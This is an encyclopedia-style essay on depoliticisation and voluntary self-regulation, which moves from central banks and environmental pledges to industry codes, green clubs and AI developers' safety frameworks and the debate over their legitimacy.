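# Depoliticisation through voluntary self-regulation in environmental and technology governance

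## What depoliticisation and voluntary self-regulation mean

Depoliticisation means taking a choice out of public contest, so that it appears technical, private or already settled. Voluntary self-regulation means that companies accept limits on their own conduct that no law requires. Political scientists developed the idea of depoliticisation to describe governments, especially those that handed control of interest rates to central banks. Self-regulation is a topic in the study of business. For example, chemical makers drew up safety codes, timber firms put labels on wood, airlines promised to offset their emissions, and since 2023 developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have published documents on how they will test their models for danger.

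The two ideas are connected when people demand a law and companies respond with a commitment of their own. Critics say this turns a dispute about what should be allowed, and who decides, into a matter of technical compliance or market choice. Defenders say companies can act sooner than legislatures and know their own plants and products better. Others hold that voluntary commitments work when they are backed by law. The sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "political" and "voluntary" each have more than one meaning.

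### What makes a question political

A question is political when people can decide it and the decision affects many others. The amount of sulphur that a power station may release over a town is a political question, because the limit could be higher or lower and everyone in the town breathes the air. Whether it will rain tomorrow is not political, because nobody decides it. Nor is the colour of a kitchen, because the choice concerns hardly anyone besides the person making it.

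The British political scientist Colin Hay combined both features in his definition of politics, which Leighton quotes in *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*: "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice". This excludes fate and anything that concerns only one individual. A question can therefore be political even if no politician has ever dealt with it. A technical question can also contain a political one that is easy to miss. A chemist can measure how much sulphur harms the lungs, but how much illness a town should accept in return for cheap electricity is a collective choice.

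In *Why We Hate Politics*, Hay (2007) adds that collective choices of this kind ultimately need binding decisions, and gives the example of environmental damage by companies. A firm that cleans up alone bears the whole cost while its rivals carry on as before. No firm can afford that unless it is confident that the others will follow, so they all keep polluting and all suffer. A regulator with power over every firm can break the deadlock, "in theory at least". Self-regulation fits this argument awkwardly, because a company that limits only itself has neither made a collective decision nor bound anyone else.

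Hay also places issues at four levels. The lowest is the realm of necessity, where people think nothing can be done. Above it are the private sphere, then the public sphere of open debate, and finally the sphere of government. Coal smoke in British cities moved up through all four. People long took it for a fact of industrial life, then saw it as a matter of what each household burned. Newspapers later argued about it, and in 1956 Parliament passed the Clean Air Act. Depoliticisation moves an issue back down these levels. For example, a government that leaves pollution to shoppers' choices about whether to buy greener goods has moved the issue from its own sphere towards the private one.

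*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, a chapter on Hay's model, objects that the ladder describes these moves without explaining them, because it leaves out the ideology and power relations that push issues down. This is a fair criticism of the ladder as a theory, but it matters less when the ladder is used to sort cases, because one can see that an issue has moved without knowing why.

### How governments depoliticise

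Most later work starts from Peter Burnham's definition, in a 2001 study of British economic policy, of depoliticisation as a way of governing that places "at one remove the political character of decision-making". Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, explains that policymakers move decisions to less visible and less accountable places to shield the government from blame for unpopular policies. When a central bank raises interest rates, for example, borrowers lose and savers gain just as they would if a minister had raised them, but the minister no longer appears to have made the choice. Ministers may even gain from this arrangement, since Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, notes that putting the contested side of governing at one remove can paradoxically increase political control.

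Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, set out a framework of principles, tactics and tools, and identify three tactics. In the institutional tactic, a government gives a decision to a body at arm's length from ministers, which has discretion within a mandate. Britain's Labour government did this in 1997, when it let the Bank of England set interest rates.

With the rule-based tactic, ministers keep the decision but announce a rule and say that it binds them. Over the economic cycle, the same government's "golden rule" allowed borrowing only for investment. Wamsley points out that governments impose such fiscal rules on themselves and frequently break or adjust them. The rules are useful in large part because they let governments appeal to discipline.

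In preference-shaping, politicians persuade people that an issue lies beyond political control, without needing a new body or rule. The centrist governments of the 1990s did this when they argued that global financial markets left them no alternative economic policy.

Depoliticisation is not bad by definition. Some democracies have commissions draw constituency boundaries because the parties in parliament have an interest in where the lines run. The economists who argued for independent central banks similarly worried that politicians would stimulate the economy before each election and leave the inflation for afterwards. Whether a case of depoliticisation is good depends on which decisions were moved and who makes them now.

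### From governments to companies

Ministers initiate all three tactics. In 2014 Matt Wood and Matthew Flinders argued that this focus on ministers was too narrow. Their short definition of depoliticisation, "the narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics" (quoted in Sweeting, 2014, *April 2014 Special Issue*), does not mention government. Wood explains in *Rethinking Depoliticisation* that earlier studies looked at ministers and ignored the media, interest groups and ordinary people, who help to determine whether depoliticisation happens or meets resistance. For example, an issue can stay in the headlines after a minister hands it to an agency.

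Wood and Flinders therefore distinguish three forms, which correspond to the rungs of Hay's ladder. Governmental depoliticisation is the delegation that Burnham described. Societal depoliticisation happens when an issue drops out of public debate because politicians, journalists, campaigners or celebrities stop discussing it. Discursive depoliticisation can happen even while people are debating an issue intensely. In Wood's example, people may talk about climate change constantly, but if they all assume that humans can do nothing about it, they have no choice left to argue over. The same is true if they consider only one policy.

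Wood's list of neglected actors does not include companies, but depoliticisation needs only a small extension to cover them. A firm has no ministerial powers to delegate, but it can persuade a legislature that a matter is already being dealt with, or supply the technical terms in which everyone later discusses it. Either may narrow the public's choices, even if the firm does not intend it. As early as 1962, the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand used "depoliticisation" to describe how political ideologies were turning into administrative techniques because people agreed on the goals, a process that does not require anyone to plan it.

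Wamsley reports the criticism, from Burnham among others, that the wider concept has become all-encompassing. If every silence and every technical term counts, the word no longer distinguishes depoliticisation from anything else. The remedy is to compare where the question stood in each case before and after the company acted. Questions can also move upwards, which scholars call repoliticisation. Sweeting mentions the Berlin water company, which the city took back into public ownership.

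### Kinds of voluntary instrument

The simplest voluntary instrument is the pledge, a public promise of future conduct with no legal penalty attached to the promise itself. Durkee (2025), in *The Click-and-Commit World Order*, stresses that pledgers each decide alone what to promise, without bargaining with one another. They usually respond to a call from what Durkee terms a pledging platform, a framework that names a goal, collects the promises and usually publishes them. The platform is often little more than a website. Because a pledge constrains only the pledger, making one requires no public authority, so companies, cities and universities can pledge as well as states. Pledges are framed in terms of "ambition" rather than the "obligation" found in treaties.

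Platforms differ widely in how much they ask of members. Net Zero Space, an initiative against orbital debris, accepts new supporters by e-mail and does not monitor whether they keep their promises. Amazon's satellite project promised there to bring its satellites out of orbit within a year of the end of their mission. The United Nations Global Compact, which has more than 20,000 companies, at first asked members only to endorse its principles and report on progress. It later also asked them to make specific promises, which they would review and renew. The UN's climate portal listed 43,135 actors when Durkee wrote, and presented all their information "as reported", without endorsing it. The Science Based Targets initiative is stricter and requires members' targets to fit climate science. The clothing retailer H&M's target there is to cut absolute "scope 3" emissions (those of its suppliers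 and customers, outside its own operations) by 56 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. An outsider could find out whether H&M missed this target, because it has a quantity, a starting point and a date.

Pledges are one of several kinds of instrument, which differ in who writes the rules, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. The table shows the usual pattern, though some schemes depart from it.

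| Instrument | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | The company | The company, if anyone | Bad publicity |
| Industry code | A trade association and its members | The association, or each member for itself | A warning, at most expulsion |
| Negotiated agreement | An industry and a government together | Often both, from the industry's figures | The government may legislate |
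| Government-sponsored programme | A public agency, for companies that choose to join | The agency, largely from members' reports | Loss of membership and recognition |
| Certification | A standards body | An auditor, whom the company usually hires | Loss of the certificate or label |
| Company safety framework | The AI developer | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside testers | Whatever the developer has promised, unless it revises the document |

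Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985, is an industry code for chemical manufacturers. European carmakers negotiated an agreement with the European Commission in 1998 on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. Such agreements usually carry a credible threat of binding law if voluntary action falls short. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme was a government-sponsored scheme that invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The Forest Stewardship Council's label on timber is a certification.

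A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It typically contains capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the table, it looks much like a unilateral pledge, but it is longer and more technical.

Some arrangements are partly voluntary and partly compulsory. Under the Paris climate agreement, states must submit a national contribution every five years and account for it, but each state chooses what its contribution contains. Durkee counts this as pledging inside a treaty. A law that required AI developers to publish safety frameworks but let them decide the contents would work the same way.

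### What self-regulation is not

Self-regulation is different from deregulation, though the two often occur together and people then confuse them. Deregulation is the removal of a legal rule. A government that repeals an emissions limit has deregulated whether or not factories promise anything afterwards, and a factory can promise to emit less than an existing limit allows.

Delegation to a public agency differs from self-regulation, in which a body sets the limits that it must itself follow. The Bank of England's control of interest rates is depoliticisation by Burnham's definition, but it is not self-regulation, because the Bank is a public body with legal powers that Parliament gave it and can take back.

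Co-regulation lies between self-regulation and ordinary law. A statute or regulator sets the aim, an industry body writes and applies the detailed rules, and the regulator keeps the power to intervene. Britain has regulated broadcast advertising this way since 2004. The Advertising Standards Authority, funded by the advertising industry, handles complaints, and the communications regulator Ofcom can intervene if needed. Broadcasters cannot opt out, so the arrangement is no longer voluntary.

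### Who does the checking

"Independent" is probably used more loosely than any other term in the field. Self-evaluation is a company's assessment of its own conduct or product. It can be honest, and it can be very thorough because nobody else has the same access. But the company decides what to measure and which results to release.

A third-party audit is done by an outside body, though the company may still choose and pay it. The auditor can catch errors and false statements, but it usually works to terms the company has agreed and may hope to be hired again the next year.

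An outside overseer is independent only if its appointment, pay, access and right to publish do not depend on the company it assesses. A factory inspector meets these conditions if the state appoints and pays the inspector, the law gives the inspector a right of entry, and the inspectorate can publish its findings. If any condition is missing, the overseer is only partly independent. For example, a public laboratory that can test a product only when the manufacturer agrees to lend it depends on the manufacturer for access, even if taxpayers fund every test.

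### A factory owner's promise

Suppose a factory owner promises in 2025 to halve the factory's emissions by 2030 and to publish a report each year. This is a unilateral pledge. The owner wrote the rule and checks compliance, and a breach would harm the owner's reputation at most. The pledge is not deregulation, because no rule has been repealed, and it is neither delegation nor co-regulation, because no agency or statute backs it. The annual report is self-evaluation. If the owner hires an engineering firm to confirm the figures, that is a third-party audit. It becomes independent oversight only if someone such as a state inspector can enter the factory and publish findings without the owner's permission.

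The owner has also decided what "halve" means. If the factory emits 1,000 tonnes now but emitted 1,400 in 2019, halving the 2019 figure means cutting today's emissions by 30 per cent, to 700 tonnes. If the promise is instead to halve emissions per unit of output, and output doubles, the owner will have kept it even though the factory still emits 1,000 tonnes in 2030.

Whether the promise depoliticises anything depends on how the town responds. If the council was debating a legal limit and continues to do so, the decision stays with the council, which can take the pledge into account. If the council drops the limit because it believes the owner is dealing with the problem, a choice about everyone's air has moved from government to a private firm. This would also be a small case of pre-emption, in which voluntary action lowers the demand for binding rules. If the owner says that half is the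 most the machinery allows, and nobody in the town can check, people may stop thinking of the figure as a choice.

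## The case that voluntary self-regulation removes choices from politics

If the people of a town stop thinking of a factory's emissions as something they could change, critics would say that the owner's promise has depoliticised the matter, even if the owner keeps the promise. Their argument doesn't depend on companies lying or breaking their word. At its strongest it runs like this:

1. The issue involves conflicts of value and interest, so no expert can settle it by measurement alone.
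2. A voluntary scheme restates the issue as a task with a metric.
3. The companies choose the metric, what it covers and what level is acceptable.
4. Meeting the metric then stands in for an answer to the original question.
5. The people who bear the risk lose a place where they could contest it.

No single author makes all five claims in this form. The claims draw on research into an aid project in Lesotho, climate policy, and software for AI engineers. The evidence that organisations restate conflicts as technical tasks is much stronger than the evidence that people lose the chance to object. The first can happen without the second, as when a company announces a metric that nobody outside it accepts as an answer to the conflict.

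### How a conflict becomes a technical task

In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), the anthropologist James Ferguson studied the Thaba-Tseka project, which foreign donors and the government of Lesotho ran in the country's mountains from 1975 to 1984. Planners saw overgrazed pasture and herders who would not sell their cattle even in a drought, so they proposed better breeds, a livestock market and fenced grazing land.

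Ferguson explained the same facts differently. Lesotho had lost its best farmland to South Africa, and many of its men could earn money only in South African mines. The work was dangerous and irregular, and the miners had no bank accounts, so they saved for retirement by buying cattle. If they had all sold in a drought, prices would have collapsed. Fencing the common pasture would have taken it from most villagers and given it to a few. In his account, the district was poor because of land, wages and apartheid. These were matters on which people had opposed interests, and the planners left them out.

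Thought Provokers' *Constructing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)* reproduces a passage in which Ferguson notes that development writers knew Lesotho's government was unelected and unpopular, but could not mention it in a World Bank report. An aid agency can pay for fodder and fencing but can do little about who owns land in South Africa, so its staff had no use for an analysis that started with land ownership.

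Officials also treated disagreement as a lack of knowledge. Extracts in Thought Provokers' *Practicing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)* describe stock owners who refused the new breeds because the animals were less hardy and growing their fodder would use up land that families needed for food. Officials nearly always recorded this as a failure to understand, and told Ferguson that someone needed to explain the scheme better. Meanwhile, the project hired hundreds of labourers through village committees that belonged to the ruling party. When Ferguson asked about the connection, the project's coordinator had never heard of it and said, "We can't afford to get involved with politics."

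In 1979 the project opened a grazing association on 1,500 hectares of fenced land, which evaluators from the Canadian aid agency called "an outstanding achievement". By the end of 1980 people had cut or knocked down the fence in many places and stolen the gates, and someone had burned down the manager's office. The project had never had the legal power to restrict grazing.

In a 2013 interview with Gilman and Ticktin, Ferguson said that Lesotho was full of failed projects and that pointing out one more failure would have added little. He asked instead what the projects did, and answered that they expanded the state's bureaucracy while presenting its decisions as technical, whether or not the grazing improved. The same question applies to voluntary schemes, because a pledge that misses its target may still have changed what people argue about.

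The parallel is only partial, because Thaba-Tseka was a state project and nobody in it was limiting their own conduct. Ferguson shows how an organisation redescribes a conflict to fit what it can do, but not what happens when companies choose the terms. The villagers also kept contesting the scheme, using wire cutters. Ferguson allowed for this, writing that the denial of politics suspends its effects only "to the extent that it is successful".

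### One number for climate change

The geographer Erik Swyngedouw made a similar but much broader charge in *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change* in 2013. In his view, nearly everyone in public life agreed that climate change was grave and that societies had to change. They debated technologies, organisational details and timing, but not whether the economic order that produces the emissions should continue. Wood and Flinders would call this discursive depoliticisation.

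A tonne of carbon dioxide from a hospital's generator warms the planet exactly as much as a tonne from a private jet, which is why a single carbon price makes sense to economists. But many people think the hospital has the better claim to emit, and counting tonnes leaves that judgement out. Once governments created permits, traders could buy and sell them, and Swyngedouw reports that trade in carbon futures and options on the European exchange grew from nothing in 2005 to over 3 billion tonnes by June 2010. Self-assessment, accounting rules and benchmarks developed around the market, and carbon credits are part of the same system. Swyngedouw objects that all this administration lets energy use keep rising.

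Swyngedouw's essay is short and theoretical, and it offers little evidence that people stopped debating any issue. The consensus was also less complete than the essay suggests. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that Swyngedouw treats as the centre of the system, and American politicians fought openly over climate bills. Kyoto also set binding targets for rich countries, so if it depoliticised the climate, the harm cannot come only from schemes being voluntary.

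### Every rule closes some questions

One could make the same complaint about any rule. A speed limit replaces a hard question (how many deaths is faster travel worth?) with a number, and drivers who obey it rarely think about the question. Swyngedouw accepts the point and writes that environmental intervention is "necessarily about temporary closure", which always excludes somebody.

Laws settle questions too, so critics of voluntary self-regulation have to object to how a question was settled and who can reopen it. Parliament can change a speed limit after a debate that anyone can follow, and voters can remove the members who got it wrong. When a company picks its own metric, outsiders can complain, but only the company can change the metric.

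Legislation can also take choices out of politics. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act requires things like fairness and human oversight, then leaves standards bodies to turn those words into technical specifications. Engineers will settle much of what the words Parliament voted on mean, in a process that few citizens will hear about. The critics' argument is therefore strongest when the alternative to self-regulation is a rule that the public can reopen, and weaker when it is a statute of this kind.

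A more damaging objection is that critics have stretched the concept of depoliticisation so far that nothing could refute it. According to ECPS's *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism* (2025), a report on a summer school lecture, Swyngedouw now argues that both liberal and radical climate discourse depoliticise because they focus on carbon emissions. By that standard, a minister who sets up a permit market and a protester who blocks a road to demand faster cuts both depoliticise the climate. Few climate campaigns would seem to escape the charge, except those against capitalism. Swyngedouw may be right that capitalism drives emissions, but that is a claim about what causes climate change, and someone can reject it and still be acting politically.

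It is safer to make the narrower claim that a particular scheme took a particular choice away from people who had been contesting it. That claim is worth testing because it could be false.

### When a passed test becomes the answer

AI engineers can download ethics toolkits, which contain checklists, worksheets, discussion cards and often code that tests a model for bias. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined what kind of work these toolkits prescribe. In 2021 they gathered 57 candidates from research papers and from Google searches like those a practitioner might run. They dropped 30 for reasons such as being meant for classrooms, giving no concrete guidance or showing little sign of use. They chose the remaining 27 for variety, so the sample doesn't represent the field statistically. Technology companies wrote or helped write 16 of the 27. Each researcher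 read a third of the toolkits closely, and the three then sorted passages into themes together.

Wong and colleagues found a mismatch between what toolkit makers said about ethics and what their toolkits helped people do. Several makers called fairness a "sociotechnical" problem, meaning one that involves people and institutions as well as code, and many urged users to consult those whom a system might harm. Yet they gave little guidance on how to find these people or work with them, and they mostly imagined outsiders supplying information, with no power over the design. The toolkits' detailed support was for statistical work by engineers. Many makers also assumed that an employee who noticed a problem could change the product, but only one toolkit offered any help with organising at work. Wong and colleagues conclude that toolkits may act as a "technology of de-politicization", a phrase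 they borrow from earlier work, by replacing social and political questions with technical fixes.

One tool in the sample, The Bias Report, shows how passing a test can replace the question of what counts as fair. If every fairness metric comes out fair, its makers write, the report "will evaluate the current model as fair". But people disagree about which metrics to use. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 80 jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are assessed as qualified. An employer who hires those 80 people has followed the assessment without regard to sex. Yet the women's success rate is only 60 per cent of the men's, and a common American rule of thumb treats anything below 80 per cent as a warning of discrimination. To satisfy that rule, the employer could hire 44 men and 36 women, but would then be rejecting 6 men assessed as qualified and hiring 6 women assessed as unqualified.

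Which result is fairer depends on whether the assessment measures ability or past advantage, and on who should bear the harm if it is wrong. Software can calculate both results but can't determine which is fairer. The makers of Google's What-If tool write that there is no one right definition of fairness and that people, not computers, should decide. In practice, though, the people who run the tool decide, and applicants have no part in the decision.

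Wong and colleagues studied documents and didn't watch anyone use the toolkits, so "may" is the right word in their conclusion. An engineer could use a checklist to force a discussion that managers would rather avoid. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which is in their sample, is a counterexample. It gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors about a particular automated system, so the people affected can use it to start an argument.

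### Who may set the limit

Companies sometimes choose the metric and the acceptable level themselves, as AI developers do when they write capability thresholds into their safety frameworks. This isn't obviously wrong, since democracies also leave many decisions to experts, such as central bankers. Whether it is legitimate depends on whether those who decide have any right to do so.

Rost tries to answer that for AI by rating six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing against six conditions for legitimate authority from political theory. One arrangement is the voluntary commitments of AI companies, which include the promises developers made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another is the regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

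| Condition | What it requires | FDA | AI companies' commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public reasons that those affected could accept | Adequate | Failing |
| Accountability | A body that can see, question and punish | Strong | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Someone outside can correct or halt the system | Strong | Strained |
| Non-domination | Those affected can challenge and reverse decisions | Adequate | Failing |
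| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the lowest level that works | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | No single failure brings the arrangement down | Strained | Failing |

The FDA's ratings help answer the objection about central banks. Its reviewers are unelected experts who apply technical criteria, and most patients could not follow their reasoning. But Congress gave the agency its mandate, its advisory committees meet in public, and it can recall a device. Parliament likewise gave the Bank of England its mandate, but nobody gave AI companies a mandate to decide how much risk the public should accept. A legislature that knows about a company's framework and chooses not to act has arguably delegated the decision by default, but it has done so without setting an aim or giving anyone the job of checking.

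The ratings deserve some caution because Rost devised the framework and did all the scoring, and asks for other raters to test it. More importantly, the result for legitimacy nearly follows from the definitions. Rost rates an arrangement as failing if private actors exercise "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. A voluntary scheme has no democratic authorisation almost by definition, so the rating depends mostly on the assumption that the companies are exercising authority at all. A defender could reply that a bakery that limits the salt in its bread governs nobody, and customers can shop elsewhere. The comparison fails when the risk falls on people who never bought the product. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients can't avoid the danger by choosing another chatbot.

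Rost also acknowledges that the companies have done more on safety than any law required. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but it does not let the state stop a release.

### Whether people lose the chance to object

The claim that people lose a place to contest the risk is the hardest to establish. There is a good argument that pledges instead politicise the risk, because they give campaigners something to hold a company to. If a firm promises to halve its emissions and fails, critics can say that it broke its word, which is easier to prove and more embarrassing than the charge that it pollutes too much.

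Low (2026), in *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, offers a partial test. Low conducted nine interviews with staff of environmental and digital-rights groups and analysed eight reports, briefings and statements on AI's energy use and climate effects. Many of the groups went well beyond debating details, which would not be expected if the industry's promises had closed the subject. For the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, more than 130 organisations signed a statement with 15 demands for keeping AI within environmental limits, and they also called for public representation in decisions about what computation is used for. One interviewee, however, said that some basic arguments had become very hard to make: "Do we need so much computation? And who owns the benefits from that computation?" The interviewee thought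 this was because national and EU industrial policy had become bound up with building the infrastructure. That fits the critics' worry that choices are slipping out of reach, although the obstacle in this case was government policy rather than a company's pledge.

The groups also challenged the industry's metrics. A data centre that uses 100 megawatt-hours at night can buy 100 megawatt-hours of solar power generated at noon and call itself fully renewable for the year. The same interviewee wanted operators to show that newly added renewable power from the same region matched their use in every hour. The data centre in this example would score zero on that standard. Greenpeace had used such comparisons to shame companies as early as 2017, in a report on the energy that powered their digital services.

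The question was therefore still in public debate, though it had become harder to raise. It is less clear whether the campaigners can do much with it. In one organisation with about 150 staff, only the interviewee and one or two part-time colleagues worked on AI, and the interviewee thought that a group of six would have almost no time to think about it. Most of the large traditional environmental groups were not leading the work, which often fell to whoever looked after the technology. Campaigners also lacked data because AI companies would not share their emissions figures. Low's groups wanted enforced transparency, which suggests that they found voluntary disclosure of little use in their campaigns.

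The sample is skewed towards finding dispute, since Low sought out groups that had already published on AI or had staff working on it, and would have missed groups that had lost interest or never noticed the issue. Low also did not study corporate pledges directly, so the interviews can't show whether they helped or hindered the campaigners. The interviews do count against the strong claim that industry-led governance leaves people nowhere to object. They don't rule out the weaker claim that it leaves only a few overworked people to object, without access to the figures.

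A pledge probably helps campaigners only if it sets a numerical target and a deadline, outsiders can get the data, and someone has the time to check. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" meets none of these conditions.

### Signs that a scheme has depoliticised an issue

Testing the charge in a particular case requires comparing what people publicly argued about before and after the scheme began. If debate in hearings and newspapers has shifted from whether to allow an activity at all to only how to measure it, that supports the critics. If people still dispute the limit itself, that counts against them, however technical the scheme may be.

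Officials often record their reasons, and these records can show whether a voluntary scheme replaced a political decision or informed one. A minister might shelve a bill because the main companies have joined the scheme, or use the figures those companies report to draft the bill.

It also helps to look at how the company responded when outsiders asked for a stricter level or a wider scope. If it agreed, or had to defend its refusal before someone who could overrule it, the metric is still open to challenge. If it only explained the existing metric again, it was treating the objection as a misunderstanding, as the officials in Lesotho did.

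When people stop campaigning after an industry makes a voluntary pledge, it may be because the industry really has cleaned up, because they are tired, or because they have come to believe that nothing else is possible. Only the last is depoliticisation. Researchers can ask former campaigners whether they got what they wanted and, if not, where they would go to ask for it now. They can also look at a similar industry that made no pledge. If interest faded there just as fast, the pledge was probably not the cause.

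Technical language on its own is weak evidence that self-regulation has removed a choice from politics, since a statute on sulphur contains as much of it as any corporate code. The absence of a law is also weak evidence, because a legislature may have debated a bill in public and voted it down. In that case the critics of self-regulation lost, but the choice stayed in politics.

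## The case for voluntary self-regulation

Defenders of voluntary self-regulation argue that legislatures often can't make the kind of public decision critics usually compare it with, one that voters can follow and reopen. Legislatures may not know enough to write a good rule, may finish it after the technology has changed, or may be too divided to vote at all, and they have no authority over factories abroad. Few defenders want to scrap existing laws. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, the political scientists Prakash and Potoski credit the American pollution laws of the 1970s with dramatic cuts in industrial pollution and treat voluntary programmes as an addition to them.

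### What companies know

A regulator who wants to cut solvent fumes from paint shops has to find out which steps release them, what could replace those steps and what each change would cost. Paint shop managers learn most of this by running their shops. If the regulator instead orders every shop to fit the same filter, a shop that could have switched to water-based paint for half the price still has to buy the filter. If shops set their own targets, that shop can choose the cheaper option.

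This is a good argument against prescribing equipment but a weaker one against law, because a tax on fumes or a legal limit on the total would also let each shop choose its method.

Regulators also struggle to find out whether companies obey the law. According to Prakash and Potoski, a large American plant might need 100 separate permits, yet between 1996 and 1998 officials inspected fewer than 1 per cent of the country's 122,226 large regulated facilities for air, water and hazardous waste pollution. When inspections are this rare, the law relies largely on companies to comply voluntarily, so it can differ less from self-regulation in practice than in principle.

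In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, the American policy analyst Dean Ball writes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate formally whether an AI system is safe or reliable, and that people can describe their goals for it only vaguely. A government that legislated now would be enforcing aims it could not define. Ball would rather have private bodies work out the rules first, with the government overseeing them.

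In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend standards bodies, where engineers agree on things like the format of web pages. Many of these bodies let academics and campaign groups take part alongside companies, and nobody has to adopt the standards they produce. Mueller and Yoo concede that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that differ from the public's, and they rely on open participation to keep those people in check. Their defence doesn't cover a safety framework that one AI developer writes for itself, because no outsider has a vote on it.

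### Writing rules and correcting them

Ball also argues that governments are slow for a good reason. A state can seize people's property and imprison them, so its rules should be predictable and hard to change. A private body has no such powers, so it can safely revise its rules often. Several bodies can try different rules at once, and a government can later write the best ones into law.

Suppose a rule requires AI developers to run a particular hacking test before each release. If every new model gets full marks within six months, the test no longer shows which models are the most dangerous. A company can replace the test in a week, but if a statute names it, the legislature has to amend the statute. Six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Townhall's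 *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, praised the accord on these grounds, arguing that federal agencies would have needed years to write equivalent rules.

The speed of AI development can also be a reason for distrust. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from leading safety work at OpenAI, noted in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. He concluded that the accord was no substitute for law.

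Revising a rule after it fails works only if people notice the failure and survive it. In an essay, Ball likened the current debate on AI policy to arguing about environmental permits aboard a spacecraft on its way to settle Mars, when the crew still has to work out how to get food and water. A reader commented that permits would quickly become a priority if someone planned to pour toxic chemicals into the water supply. By April 2026, Ball accepted in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that laissez-faire was unlikely to work. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Ball still wanted private bodies to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

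### Borders and deadlocked legislatures

The law professor Michael Vandenbergh uses "private environmental governance" to mean pursuing public ends through private standards, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution. In *Private Environmental Governance* (2013), he counts roughly two dozen major environmental statutes that the US Congress passed between 1970 and 1990, and none from 1991 to 2012. Public support for environmental protection had stayed fairly strong, but in his view people had begun to express it through what they bought and whom they invested in or lent to.

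Private rules can also reach places that national law can't. An American retailer may buy towels from a dye works in a country where inspectors rarely visit. Congress cannot set limits for that country's rivers, but the retailer can write a wastewater limit into its contract, send its own inspector, and stop ordering if the dye works breaks the limit. In *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (2007), Vandenbergh found that more than half of the largest firms in eight retail and industrial sectors imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers.

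By 2013 private certifiers covered about 14 per cent of the world's temperate forests and 7 per cent of the fish caught for people to eat. American companies were spending over $500 million a year on environmental investigations before business deals, more than the $400 million budget of the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement office. But this comparison overstates the role of private governance, since buyers pay for many of these investigations because federal law can make the owner of contaminated land clean it up.

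Vandenbergh and Gilligan (2015), in *Beyond Gridlock*, complain that experts compare every climate measure with a carbon price, which most economists favour but Congress was not going to pass. They call this "panacea bias" and argue that it leads experts to skip the question of whether a private scheme is better than nothing or worse than a law. By their estimate, private efforts by companies and households could cut emissions by about a billion tons a year between 2016 and 2020, a quarter of the cut they thought would give the world another decade to act. This figure is a forecast of what was achievable and does not measure what companies actually did.

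Their condition is that private schemes must not make better government action less likely. They take this danger seriously, citing a psychologist's finding that farmers who took one step against climate change became less supportive of climate policy. But they judge the risk to be low because federal action was already unlikely.

Legislative deadlocks can break, however, so a defender's prediction that no law is coming can be wrong. Congress tightened the law on toxic chemicals in 2016, and in 2020 it ordered a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. Both laws had support from industry and from both parties. Vanderbilt University's *Private Climate Governance Primer* (2025) therefore overstates the older argument when it says that there has been no federal pollution control legislation since 1992.

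### Green clubs

None of this explains why a company would spend money to follow a rule it could ignore. Potoski and Prakash answer this with the theory of green clubs, which they set out in full in *Green Clubs* (2013).

Some customers, lenders and neighbours would reward a clean factory if they could recognise one. But they can't see inside, and any factory can say that it is clean, so the clean ones earn nothing extra. A club lets firms that meet its standard use its name, so outsiders can see which firms to reward. Economists call a benefit like this a club good because the organisers can withhold it from non-members, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others. The club therefore gives firms a private reason to provide clean air, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it.

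The organisers have to decide how strict the entry standard should be. A strict standard requires a lot of each member, but few firms join. More join if it is lax, but membership then does little to distinguish them, especially if the whole industry belongs. The American green-building scheme LEED deals with this by offering four levels, from Certified to Platinum, so builders can choose how much to take on.

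The organisers also have to stop members from using the name while ignoring the standard, which Potoski and Prakash call shirking. They list three "swords" against shirking: outside audits, publication of results, and penalties.

Consider a club of ten factories. Meeting the standard costs each one $3 million a year, and while buyers trust the club, its name brings each member $5 million a year in extra profit. Joining is therefore worth $2 million. An eleventh factory has older machinery and would have to spend $6 million, so it stays out. (The firms that join may thus be the ones that were nearly clean already. This is a selection effect, a difference that existed before anyone joined and that people can mistake for the club's achievement.)

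Now suppose some members secretly stop complying. Buyers can't tell which ones, but they gradually learn how many, and they value the name less in proportion.

| Members shirking | Value of the name to each member | Net gain to an honest member | Net gain to a shirker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $2 million | n/a |
| 1 | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| 4 | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |
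| 6 | $2 million | –$1 million | $2 million |
| 10 | $0 | n/a | $0 |

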